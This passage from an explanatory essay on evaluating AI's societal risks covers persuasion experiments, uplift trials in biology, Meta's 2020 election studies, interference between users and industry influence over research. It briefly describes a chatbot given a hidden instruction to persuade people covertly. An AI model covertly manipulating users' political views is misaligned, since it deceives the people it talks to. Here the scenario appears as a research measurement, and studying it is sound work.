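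They also contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among the 2,782 people who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Politeness towards a researcher is unlikely to last that long, so some of the change seems to have been real. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance. They found no lasting effect on donations when they repeated the offer about four and a half months later.

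### From a laboratory effect to an electorate

So far there is little sign that AI persuasion on this scale is happening outside experiments. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies that investigated influence campaigns using their models found little evidence that people had shared the content widely. They add that only around 1% of content flagged as misleading on social media counts as AI-generated.

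Both findings are incomplete. A company can describe only the campaigns it caught. The 1% figure covers public posts that somebody identified as misleading and as AI-made, so it leaves out accurate but one-sided arguments and private conversations with chatbots. It is also a share of posts and doesn't measure how many people saw them or changed their minds. The closest thing to a field test, the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues with a hidden instruction to persuade, also produced only a small shift. But practice is changing, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite 2026 reports of campaigns and covert operations using AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters.

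Bengio and colleagues give several reasons why effects could be smaller outside the laboratory. Getting a message to people often costs more than writing it, people have more to lose from changing a belief that matters to them, and they hear from several sides.

The illustrative example below shows how quickly these differences add up. The starting effect of 12 points and the 40% that remains after a month come from the 2025 experiments, but the figures for reach and for the opposing side are invented. Each row gives the average shift on the 100-point scale across the whole electorate after one more step.

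| Step | One conversation | Repeated, personalized, wider reach |
|---|---|---|
| Shift straight after a conversation | 12 points | 15 points |
| Voters who have such conversations | 5%, leaving 0.6 | 25%, leaving 3.75 |
| Share of the shift that lasts to election day | 40%, leaving 0.24 | 66%, leaving 2.5 |
| Net of chatbots arguing the other side | 40%, leaving 0.1 | 40%, leaving 1.0 |

In the first case, one voter in twenty has a single persuasive conversation a month before the vote. The last step assumes that 70% of the conversations argue for a policy and 30% argue against it with equal skill, so 40% of the effect remains after the two sides offset each other. The 12-point laboratory effect becomes an average shift of about a tenth of a point, 125 times smaller. The effect on votes for a party could be smaller still than the effect on opinions about a policy.

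AI adds less than a tenth of a point if chatbots take over work that people used to do. Suppose half of those voters would otherwise have talked to a canvasser who moved them by 7 points, and that the canvasser's effect would have faded at the same rate. AI's contribution then starts at 8.5 points and ends at about 0.07.

The second case shows how the effect could grow. It assumes that a voter has one conversation a month for six months, that each adds the same shift, and that 40% of whatever is left survives each month. A month after the last conversation, the accumulated effect is

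0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + 0.4⁴ + 0.4⁵ + 0.4⁶ ≈ 0.66

of one conversation's immediate effect, instead of 0.4. Both assumptions are questionable. Later conversations probably add less, because a person who already agrees has less room to move. The average effect in the 2025 experiments was 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start, against 9.4 overall. But effects also seem to fade more slowly after the first month. Losing 60% every month would leave about a hundredth of one per cent after ten months, whereas the AI in the 2026 experiments kept about 14% of its effect. Nobody in either project tested whether repeated conversations build on one another.

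Personalization accounts for the extra 3 points in the first row, which is at the upper end of what studies have found. In the 2025 experiments, giving the model information about the person it was talking to added only 0.43 points. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed, with some studies finding about 3 points and others little or nothing.

The second result is ten times the first, mostly because of reach, which multiplies the effect by 5. Repetition multiplies it by about 1.7 and personalization by 1.25. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) similarly say that exposure to digital content varies far more than its persuasiveness per exposure. An official who wanted to know whether AI could swing a particular election would learn more from a good estimate of how many voters talk politics with chatbots, and which side those chatbots take, than from another experiment that measured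 the 12 points more precisely. The calculation also leaves out interference between voters, which has to be studied with experiments on whole networks.

### Uplift studies in biology

Uplift studies estimate marginal risk in the same way, using success at a task as the outcome. Biology has received particular attention because of fears that AI could help untrained people produce a dangerous pathogen.

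The early trials of whether language models give people uplift, or extra help, with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons were small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares the trials since 2023. In a 2024 trial, 15 teams played attackers, and those with a language model did not do significantly better than those with only the web (p = 0.64). Anthropic ran a laboratory trial with eight people in 2025 and found no evidence of uplift. In a 2025 pilot with two groups of five, the AI group did somewhat better, but the trial was too small to support a conclusion. Other tests reported large uplift ratios, such as 2.53 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, without a statistical test. Companies have nonetheless adopted safeguards partly because of such results.

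Two larger studies appeared in February 2026, and their results seem to conflict. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices difficult problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to several AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with an expert baseline, the novices with AI beat experts who worked without it.

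The interval is well away from 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the design was looser than in a textbook trial. Ten participants from outside the sciences did most kinds of task, alternating between working with and without AI in a fixed pattern. The other 47 mostly did one long task each, with or without AI. The researchers logged AI use on their own platform but could not rule out its use elsewhere. Most importantly, the outcome was the accuracy of answers on a screen.

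Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices do physical laboratory work. The research organisation Active Site ran the trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. They registered the plan in advance, and the staff who judged the work didn't know who had produced it. The primary outcome was completing three core tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus.

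Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), and so did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

In a post published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's senior authors explained its purpose. In early 2025 an OpenAI model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but nobody knew whether a novice could use that knowledge to do laboratory work. Zhang and colleagues measured uplift in answering questions about biology, while Hong and colleagues found no clear uplift in carrying out experiments. Both studies can be right because these are different skills. Hong and colleagues point out that randomized trials in software development and education have also often produced results that benchmarks would not have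 predicted.

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, AI models working alone often scored higher than novices who had the same models to help them. This suggests that the gap also arises because participants used the models poorly or overruled correct answers. A test of the model alone can therefore overestimate what its users will achieve, at least until they learn to use it better.

### Why a non-significant result doesn't show the absence of uplift

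The confidence interval in the Active Site trial runs from a quarter of the normal success rate to more than two and a half times that rate, so the trial doesn't rule out that AI helps novices in the laboratory. There were so few successes that one more in the AI group would have made the two groups' rates almost equal.

The statistical power of a trial is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. It depends on the number of participants and on how common success is. A standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

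n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI, z₁ depends on the false-positive rate the researchers accept, and z₂ on the power they want. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of people to succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. For 90% power at the usual threshold for a one-sided test, the formula gives about 72 people per group, close to the 75 they planned.

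But the tasks were much harder than they expected, and only 6.6% of the comparison group succeeded. If AI doubled the odds of success, the rate would rise to about 12.3%, and the same formula would require about 440 people per group. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Finding no significant difference in a small trial is therefore weak evidence that there is no effect. It is even weaker in the trials with eight or ten people, which could have detected only a very large effect.

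Researchers can learn more from the same participants by measuring partial progress as well as complete success. Hong and colleagues tracked how far each person got and found that the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps. They also combined all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence, in one statistical model, and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). This suggests a modest benefit, but they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is better treated as a hypothesis for the next trial than as a confirmed result.

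The same applies to the one task on which the AI group did significantly better. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded at it, compared with 62.5% of those without (p = 0.025). When researchers examine several tasks in several ways, a result like that will sometimes occur by chance.

A trial can give useful reassurance if somebody decides beforehand how much uplift would be worrying. The Active Site trial is fairly reassuring about the models and tasks it covered if only a fivefold increase matters, because both intervals end at 2.62, but it isn't reassuring if a doubling matters. In equivalence testing, the formal version of this reasoning, researchers set a smallest effect of interest and then check whether the data rule out anything larger. They then need evidence to claim "no meaningful uplift", rather than concluding it by default whenever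 a trial is too small.

How worrying uplift is depends on its effect on society, which laboratory trials don't measure. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters tried to estimate that effect. They judged that if a repeat of the trial found fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. As in the persuasion example, the estimated effect in the world is smaller than the effect in the laboratory, presumably because an attacker needs more than skill. These are judgments, and the same group had been wrong about the trial itself. Experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish.

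### How fast a trial ages

The Active Site trial ran from June to August 2025. The companies released two new models during the trial, and the researchers gave the novice participants access to both. The paper came out in February 2026. The persuasion experiments that finished in May 2026 used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which did not exist during the Active Site trial.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the trial's transcripts and records in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. They found that the AI models had often given wrong advice, including on steps that required no hands-on skill. The models of 2026 no longer made several of the most consequential mistakes and coped better with badly written questions. The reanalysis suggests that wrong advice was part of the problem,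 and that this part could disappear as models improve. Some people had instead read the original result as proof that laboratory work depends on know-how that text can't convey.

The reanalysis shows that nobody should use the 2025 estimate as an upper limit for current systems, and Hong and colleagues themselves warned against treating it as a worst case. It doesn't show that novices with today's models would succeed. Better answers to old questions are evidence about the model's output, but novices would still have to follow the advice by hand, and only a new trial could test whether they can.

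Other parts of a trial stay useful for longer. Later researchers can use the success rate of the internet-only group to estimate how hard the tasks are and how many participants they will need. They can also reuse the records of what participants asked and where they got stuck to test each new model cheaply, as SecureBio and RAND did. A government could therefore run an expensive trial occasionally and use quick tests in between to decide when the last trial's results are out of date.

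Persuasion research has a milder version of the same problem. The 2025 finding about training methods implies that a new version of a model can be several points more or less persuasive than the previous one, even if both are the same size.

### Principles for trials of AI

Medicine has detailed rules for reporting trials, including a version for medical AI, but they are mostly designed for treatments that stay the same. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adapts such rules to AI systems in general, with 33 guidelines under five principles. The principles are construct validity, internal validity, external validity, statistical conclusion validity (whether the statistical evidence is strong enough for the conclusion), and the ability of outsiders to check the work.

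Several guidelines deal with problems that drug trials don't have. For example, researchers should use the same version of a model throughout a study, since an update halfway through changes the treatment. The Active Site team deliberately allowed updates because they wanted to know what novices could do with the best models available. Both choices are defensible. Keeping one version gives a clean estimate for that system, while allowing updates gives an estimate for the best models available that summer, which nobody can replicate.

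Researchers should also record who uses AI, since unreported use in the comparison group can hide a real effect. Active Site blocked AI tools on the devices and network it provided, but four of the 76 people in the internet group reported using AI occasionally. Excluding them didn't change the conclusions. The main analysis should compare people by the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they used AI, because people who choose to use it may be more able or more motivated.

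Another guideline is to give both groups the same interface, apart from the AI's help, so that the effect of a better-designed screen isn't attributed to the AI. The neutral AI chat in the 2026 persuasion experiments meets this guideline because everyone talks to an AI and only the purpose of the conversation differs.

The guidelines recommend that researchers use the 0.005 significance threshold when calculating the sample size they need, though a looser threshold may be enough for very large preregistered studies, with more than 1,000 people per group. According to the guidelines, testing whether an effect differs between groups of people takes about four times the sample of a test for the effect itself. With tens of thousands of participants, even an effect of 0.43 points is statistically significant, so the guidelines also recommend that researchers state in advance how big an effect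 would have to be to matter in practice.

How strongly a claim is stated should also depend on how thoroughly others have checked the evidence. The guidelines describe four levels of checking. Researchers first disclose what they did, then share their data and code, then have someone independent confirm that these materials are complete and work. At the highest level, other teams rerun the analysis, try reasonable alternative analyses or repeat the experiment with new people. Replications in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half the size of the original, which is a good reason to discount any single AI trial.

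The most practical suggestion is to state the final claim using a template that specifies the people, the task, their AI access, the size of the effect with its confidence interval, the comparison, the length of the study, and what would need more evidence. Filled in for the Active Site trial, it reads roughly, "Among novices in the Boston area, eight weeks of access to mid-2025 AI models and the internet changed the rate of completing three laboratory tasks by a factor of 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) compared with the internet alone. Extending this to newer models or more skilled users requires further evidence." The claim "AI doesn't help novices make viruses" leaves out most of the information the template requires.

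The guidelines are new, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research. They cover only experiments, so they don't help with questions that can't be studied by random assignment. Their strict threshold also makes research on dangerous abilities harder. To detect the doubling of the odds in the power calculation above, a two-sided test at 0.005 would need about 850 people per group, and a laboratory that struggled to supervise 153 people will not be able to supervise 1,700. In any trial small enough for it to run, most real effects would fail the test. The guidelines also advise researchers to report the exact p-value, the size of the effect and its interval, and to grade the evidence as "suggestive" or "strong" where others would write "non-significant". This advice therefore matters most for the trials that are hardest to enlarge.

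## Platform experiments and the data companies hold

The persuasion and biology trials recruited people and gave them tasks. A company that runs a platform can instead change what millions of people see in ordinary use and record how they behave afterwards. Most published experiments of this kind concern social media, where an algorithm chooses which posts appear in each person's feed. The arguments about these experiments apply to AI because a change to a popular chatbot also reaches millions of people at once, and the company that makes the change holds the data.

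Computational social scientists expect researchers running such studies to preregister their outcomes and analysis, state the estimand, and defend the causal design by naming the assumptions under which the comparison measures an effect and giving reasons to believe them. For instance, some researchers estimated Facebook's effect on students' mental health from its gradual spread across college campuses. Their estimate is sound only if the colleges that got Facebook early weren't already changing in some other way. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* that randomized trials also depend on assumptions, and that one of the most important often fails on a social network.

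### Votes that spread through friends

Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, tested whether a message on Facebook could raise turnout. On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, about 60 million adult users saw a box at the top of their feed that encouraged them to vote, linked to information about polling places and had an "I Voted" button. The box also showed the faces of up to six friends who had already clicked the button. Another 611,044 people saw the box without the faces, and a control group of 613,096 saw no box.

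Users could click the button without voting, so the researchers also checked public voting records for 6.3 million users. People who saw the box with faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to have voted than the control group, while the box without faces had no measurable effect. The researchers estimated that the message directly produced about 60,000 extra votes among users they could match to voting records.

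The study then compared the close friends of people who had seen the message with the close friends of people in the control group. For each close friend who saw the message, a person was 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote. The average user had about ten close friends, so these effects added up to about 280,000 more votes. Friends who interacted less on the site had no detectable influence on each other's voting.

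A simple comparison of the main group with the control group could not have found those 280,000 votes. About 98% of users saw the box with faces, so people in the control group also had friends who saw it, and any influence from friends raised turnout in both groups. The researchers could find the indirect effect only because they had Facebook's records of who was friends with whom.

Both totals are uncertain. The standard error of the direct effect is 0.17 points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 9,000 to 111,000 votes. For the effect through friends, the researchers simulated other random assignments of the messages, and 95% of the simulated effects fell between −0.181 and 0.174. The observed effect, 0.224, lies slightly outside that range. Jones, Bond and colleagues repeated the experiment during the 2012 presidential election and again found a significant increase in voting (*Social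 influence and political mobilization*, 2017). Neither experiment shows which candidates gained, since the extra voters may have split between the parties.

### The Meta 2020 election studies

In 2020 Meta let academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the US presidential election. The lead academic authors had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. The team registered its analysis plans before it had the data. Meta paid for the research but did not pay the academics. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* lists six of the resulting papers, several of them in *Science* and *Nature*.

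Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the idea that echo chambers increase political polarization. The median American user got 50.4% of what they saw on Facebook from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7% from politically opposed sources. The researchers recruited 23,377 users and, for three months from 24 September 2020, moved like-minded sources down the feeds of a randomly chosen half. Treated users got 36.2% of what they saw from like-minded sources, compared with 53.7% in the control group. They also saw slightly less uncivil language and fewer posts from sources that repeatedly spread misinformation.

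Their attitudes did not change measurably on any of the eight registered outcomes, which included hostility towards the other party and belief in false claims. Nyhan and colleagues used an equivalence test, which the small biology trials lacked, to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, paid people to stop using the platforms temporarily. Of 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, 27% received $150 to stay off for the six weeks before the election, and the rest received $25 to stay off for one week. Paying both groups to leave made their experiences more alike, so the trial measured the effect of five extra weeks away.

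Leaving Facebook reduced political participation by 0.167 standard deviations, mainly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer petitions online. It made people worse at recognizing recent news events and possibly better at spotting false stories. The researchers detected no change in turnout and could rule out effects larger than about 1.6 percentage points. Hostility between the parties fell by an estimated 0.031 standard deviations, equal to about a year and a half of its average rise since 1978, but this effect was not significant after correction.

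The participants were unusual. Facebook showed invitations to 10.6 million users, and fewer than 20,000 of them ended up in the main analysis. The researchers gave more weight to participants who resembled underrepresented users, but weighting cannot correct for everything that makes someone willing to give up Facebook for $150.

Other experiments in the project had similar results. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election* reports that removing political advertisements from people's feeds for six weeks had no detectable effect on polarization, knowledge or turnout. Showing users fewer reshared posts cut the amount of political news they saw but had no detectable effect on their opinions.

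According to AlgorithmWatch's *Op-Ed on questionable Meta study*, Meta and some headline writers presented such findings as causal evidence that algorithms do not harm democracy by polarizing people. The papers are more careful, at least in their lists of limitations. Allcott and colleagues warn that removing Facebook from a whole country could have different effects from removing it from one person. Nyhan and colleagues say that their design can't capture effects that built up over years of earlier use. But they also conclude that their findings "challenge popular narratives blaming social media echo chambers" for the problems of American democracy, a conclusion about a whole society drawn from a study of 23,377 people over three months.

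### Changes to the feed during the experiment

In another of the 2020 experiments, which Guess and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023, some users got posts in reverse chronological order while a control group kept the ordinary algorithm. The algorithmic feed had a 40.9% lower share of untrustworthy content, which seemed to show that the algorithm protects people from misinformation.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, found a problem with the control group. During the experiment, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the algorithm to limit false claims of voter fraud after the election. The paper by Guess and colleagues did not report them. Using Meta's dataset of links viewed on Facebook, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by around 24% in a period that began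 on election day and overlapped with the rest of the experiment.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the emergency changes caused the whole 24% fall, applied throughout the experiment and did not affect the chronological feed. If the chronological feed had 100 untrustworthy items, the algorithmic feed had 59. Without the changes, it would have had

59.1 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 78 items.

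The ordinary algorithm would then have cut untrustworthy content by about 22% instead of 41%. These assumptions favour the objection, because the changes seem to have applied for only about half of the experiment. Bagchi and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure of untrustworthy content differs from the original, and that a surge of election misinformation may have inflated their estimate of the fall. So the objection could halve the result but probably doesn't reverse it.

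This problem affects the deactivation experiment less, because its treatment ended on election day, before the fall in untrustworthy news. However, the public doesn't know exactly when most of the 63 changes took effect.

The original authors had warned that a different ranking system might give different results, but readers could not have known that the ranking system had changed partway through. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a letter by critics of the project, says that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency changes. Preregistration could not have prevented the problem, because it covered only the researchers' plans and not the company's changes to its product. Bagchi and colleagues add that a company could deliberately improve its algorithm while researchers are studying it. Their evidence does not suggest that Meta did this, and the election was reason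 enough for the changes.

AI studies have the same weakness. Under the guidelines for AI trials, researchers should use one version of a model throughout, but the developer decides whether to change the model and whether to announce the change.

### Why a trial of individuals can miss an effect on society

Even a perfectly run version of the 2020 experiments would answer a narrower question than the one people were asking. Felton (2026) examines this gap in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, using the claim that social media has damaged teenagers' mental health. Critics of that claim cite trials in which people who quit social media for a few weeks felt only slightly better. For example, *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, a study of the 2022 French presidential election, pools its own result with earlier trials and estimates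 that leaving Facebook raises well-being by 0.05 standard deviations.

Felton uses potential-outcomes notation to show what these trials leave out. Let Yᵢ(a, b) be the depression score that person i would have in a given situation. Here a is 1 if she quits social media and 0 if she doesn't, and b is 1 if everybody else quits and 0 if nobody else does. The effect of a local intervention is the average across people of

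Yᵢ(1, 0) − Yᵢ(0, 0),

and the effect of a global intervention is the average of

Yᵢ(1, 1) − Yᵢ(0, 0).

A trial that recruits scattered individuals estimates something close to the local effect. The two effects are equal only if there is no interference.

The invented scores below, for a student called Alice, show how far apart they can be. A higher score means more depression.

| | Her schoolmates keep using social media | Her schoolmates quit |
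|---|---|---|
| Alice keeps using it | 20 | 17 |
| Alice quits | 21 | 14 |

A student, Alice, might score 1 point worse if she alone quits a platform, perhaps because her friends arrange everything online and she misses out, but 6 points better if her whole school quits. A trial that recruited one such student from each school would find that quitting does slight harm, even though a rule that took the whole school off the platform would help a good deal.

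Felton describes several ways other people's use could affect somebody who has quit. Friends may show her posts on their phones, or their low mood may spread to her. They may also meet less often in person. News outlets may publish more negative stories because those get shared, and she reads the news. A trial in which one person per school quits leaves all of these effects in place.

The trials also study people who quit social media, whereas the claim is about people who join. Suppose a girl joins at 14 and gets into the habit of comparing herself with others. Three weeks away at 16 may not remove the habit, in which case quitting would help her less than joining harmed her. A test of the claim would compare a 16-year-old with two years of use to a 16-year-old with none, but the trials compare two 16-year-olds who both have two years of use, one of whom has just taken three weeks off.

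Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of a language-learning app. If researchers asked long-time users to stop for a week, their fluency would hardly fall, but nobody would conclude that the app had taught them nothing. Effects that don't reverse when the cause goes away are an example of hysteresis. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also describe a recent experiment on the platform X that provides some direct evidence of it. Switching from a chronological feed to the algorithm changed people's political attitudes, but switching the other way did not.

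Short trials can also mislead about the direction of an effect. A smoker who quits for two weeks becomes irritable and gains weight, but the health benefits come much later. A two-week trial of quitting could therefore make smoking look good for people.

Feeds add another source of interference. In the 2020 experiments, a person with a chronological feed still saw what her friends had shared, and the algorithm had helped choose what those friends saw. Both groups were therefore partly exposed to the algorithm, which would tend to shrink the difference between them. The same reasoning applies to the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues. If a developer gave everybody the secretly persuasive chatbot from that experiment, people would also hear its arguments from friends and coworkers, journalists might expose it, and opponents might respond. The effect on society could therefore be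 larger or smaller than the effect on one user.

### How far the objection goes

These arguments weaken the inference from a small trial result to a small effect on society, but they don't show that the effect is large. A near-zero result from a short trial of quitting is equally consistent with social media having done great damage and with it having done none. Felton says that the paper does not endorse the claim about teenagers, and mentions economic hardship as another plausible cause of their distress.

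The likely direction of the error is also debatable. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think that trials of individuals will usually underestimate effects, but they accept that trials can sometimes overestimate them, and that effects passing from person to person can cancel out as well as build up. The effects clearly built up in the voting experiment, but it tested a friendly reminder about something most people approve of, and hostility between parties may not spread in the same way.

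The trials are still useful. Someone thinking of leaving Facebook for a month needs to know the local effect, because everyone else will stay on it. The experiment on like-minded sources is good evidence that seeing less of them for three months does not moderate an individual's politics, contrary to what some people expected.

The interference objection risks protecting the original claim from any evidence. If interference explains every small effect, no trial of individuals could count against a claim of harm. People who raise the objection can avoid this by naming a study that would change their minds, such as a cluster-randomized trial, in which researchers assign whole schools, towns or groups of friends to the same condition. If interference matters, effects per person should be larger when whole groups change together.

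Felton cites one recent trial of this kind, by Kuipers, Irvani and Mujani, as suggestive evidence that they are. The trial also shows how difficult the method is. Only about 33% of the people around the main participants deactivated their accounts as asked, so even the treated groups still included many users.

Cluster trials need many more people as well, because students in one school resemble each other and each extra student adds less information. The usual formula multiplies the sample size by

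1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of people per group and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between groups. With 100 students per school and a ρ of 0.02, the factor is 2.98. A trial that needed 1,000 separately randomized students would need nearly 3,000, in about 30 schools. That is expensive but feasible, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues mention that a trial on teenagers' mental health with a group design is under way. Researchers can also compare whole countries, such as those with and without age limits on social media, although many other things differ between countries.

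Felton recommends combining several imperfect methods, as scientists did to establish that smoking causes lung cancer, and so do Bak-Coleman and colleagues. This works only if the methods have different weaknesses. Ten surveys are no better than one if none of them can show whether social media makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers turn to social media.

Social-media companies have long known about interference. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, the companies developed ways of randomizing clusters of connected users for their own product tests. The experiments that Meta ran with academics randomized individuals instead.

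### How companies can shape the evidence

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company can influence what scientists conclude without faking any data. The paper draws on the histories of tobacco, asbestos and oil companies, some of which knew of harms long before the public did. Technology companies are in an even stronger position, because their products collect the relevant data in normal use. The biologist Joseph Bak-Coleman is also the first author of the paper on social-media methods.

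The simplest way for a company to control evidence about its products is not to publish it. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress internal documents to support their allegation that the company had hidden research on risks to children, including in its virtual-reality products. They say that Meta deleted evidence and that its lawyers advised researchers not to collect sensitive data. Meta has replied that any such deletions would have been to protect the privacy of minors. Jason Sattizahn, a former employee who spent more than six years at Meta, called its public responses "dishonest, at best" in written answers to the Senate (*Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, 2025). Outsiders can't settle this disagreement without the records. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think the leaks point to much more hidden research, which is plausible but inferred from the few cases that came out.

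A company can also publish selectively. Facebook employees reported in 2023 that hate speech fell substantially after the company banned several key accounts. The bans followed a rise in hate speech during the protests of 2020, and it then declined on other platforms too, so some of the fall would probably have happened anyway. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no paper in which Facebook reports an intervention that failed. If a company tried 20 useless interventions and each had a 2.5% chance of looking beneficial, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one did. Readers who saw only that one would have no reason to doubt it.

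Design choices can bias a result even when researchers disclose them. Researchers at Twitter, now X, tested whether user-written notes correcting misleading posts reduced sharing, but they measured sharing only after a note had appeared. Most sharing happens before then. Later research that accounted for this delay detected no effect on the spread of misinformation.

The best-known example comes from the deactivation experiment. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who left Facebook, with a p-value of 0.015. After a correction for testing many outcomes, the p-value rose to 0.076 and the result was no longer significant. They contrast this with a Meta study from 2010 that used a threshold of p < 0.1 for benefits to well-being. The contrast is sharper with the voting experiment, in which researchers accepted an effect on turnout with a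 p-value of 0.02.

The 2.6% figure is a fall of 0.026 in an average score. Allcott and colleagues scored a vote for Trump as 1, a vote for Joe Biden as −1 and anything else as 0. The average could fall by that much if 2.6% of all participants stayed at home instead of voting for Trump, or if 1.3% switched from Trump to Biden. The fall corresponds to 1.16 percentage points of the two-party vote among the participants, which would be enough to decide a close election.

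The correction itself is reasonable. The experiment tested eight main outcomes on each of two platforms, and if neither platform had any effect, 16 tests at the 0.05 threshold would produce 0.8 false positives on average. The adjusted figure, called a q-value, estimates what share of findings would be false if the researchers accepted this result and every stronger one. They registered the 0.05 threshold for q-values in advance, so they did not choose it to hide an awkward result, and they applied the same correction to results that would not have embarrassed anyone.

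The effect may also have been smaller than the estimate. Leaving Facebook hardly changed people's opinion of Trump, and from that small change Allcott and colleagues would have expected the vote score to fall by about 0.008, not the estimated 0.026. They write in their abstract that deactivation "may have reduced" votes for Trump, which seems a fair summary.

The example is therefore weak evidence that Meta biased this study, and better evidence that standards vary across the research a company is involved in. Anyone comparing a benefit from one paper with a harm from another should compare the estimates and their intervals, because "significant" may mean different things in the two papers. The interval for the vote score, −0.046 to −0.005, excludes zero but includes effects too small to matter.

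Company funding can influence research without changing any researcher's views. If a company funds only researchers who already favour methods that tend to find small effects, those researchers publish more and get better jobs, and some later become editors and reviewers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this industrial selection and cite a precedent in heart medicine, where drug companies funded scientists whose methods tended to make certain drugs look safe.

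Disclosure helps readers judge such ties, but it is patchy. Meta's research blog lists more than a thousand people who received its grants or fellowships, while a search found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledge its funding. The first figure counts people and the second counts papers, so the gap is only a rough sign of missing disclosures. The deactivation paper is an example of good practice. Its statement lists seven current and three former Meta employees among the authors, and nine academics who had received money from the company, advised it or owned its stock.

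### Who gets the data

Companies also decide which questions outsiders can study. Many platforms gave researchers broad access to data in the mid-2010s and later withdrew it. Meta closed CrowdTangle, which researchers used to follow public posts, and X ended affordable access for academics. Where companies do supply data, outsiders often can't check it. Academics who joined Social Science One, a Meta data-sharing programme, waited almost two years for data. Several papers had come out before anyone discovered that the data left out nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say there is no sign this was deliberate. Criticism of Meta can also depend on its data, as the estimate of the 24% fall in untrustworthy news does.

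A newer collaboration between Meta and the Center for Open Science, a non-profit organisation, gives four research teams data about teenagers on Meta's platforms, but the teams can't request the specific content the teenagers saw. Yet Meta's own research found that posts related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, against 3.3% for others. A study without content data could be honest, preregistered and well run, and still be unable to find harm from such posts.

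The independent observer of the 2020 election project described the project's arrangement as "independence by permission". Bak-Coleman and colleagues nevertheless do not want to end such collaborations, since they give academics data that nobody else has. They propose that journals require ethical approval for company experiments, a requirement many journals now waive, and that companies register their experiments. Even a bare list would show how many experiments go unpublished, as trial registries do in medicine.

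The European Union has given researchers a legal right to request data from large platforms. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can apply to a national regulator for data that the company does not publish, if they need it to study systemic risks, such as harm to elections, public health or minors. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect the data. The company can ask the regulator to amend a request if it doesn't have the data or if handing the data over would endanger security or trade secrets. The detailed rules for these applications took effect on 29 October 2025. A separate provision covers data that anyone can see on the platform.

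The article would have let an independent team ask Meta for records of changes to its feed, at least where they bear on risks in Europe. It does not give researchers the power to run experiments on the platform, so they would have to find natural variation in the records. It covers AI chatbots only if they count as a large platform or search engine, or are part of one. For most questions about AI, researchers still depend on what developers choose to release.

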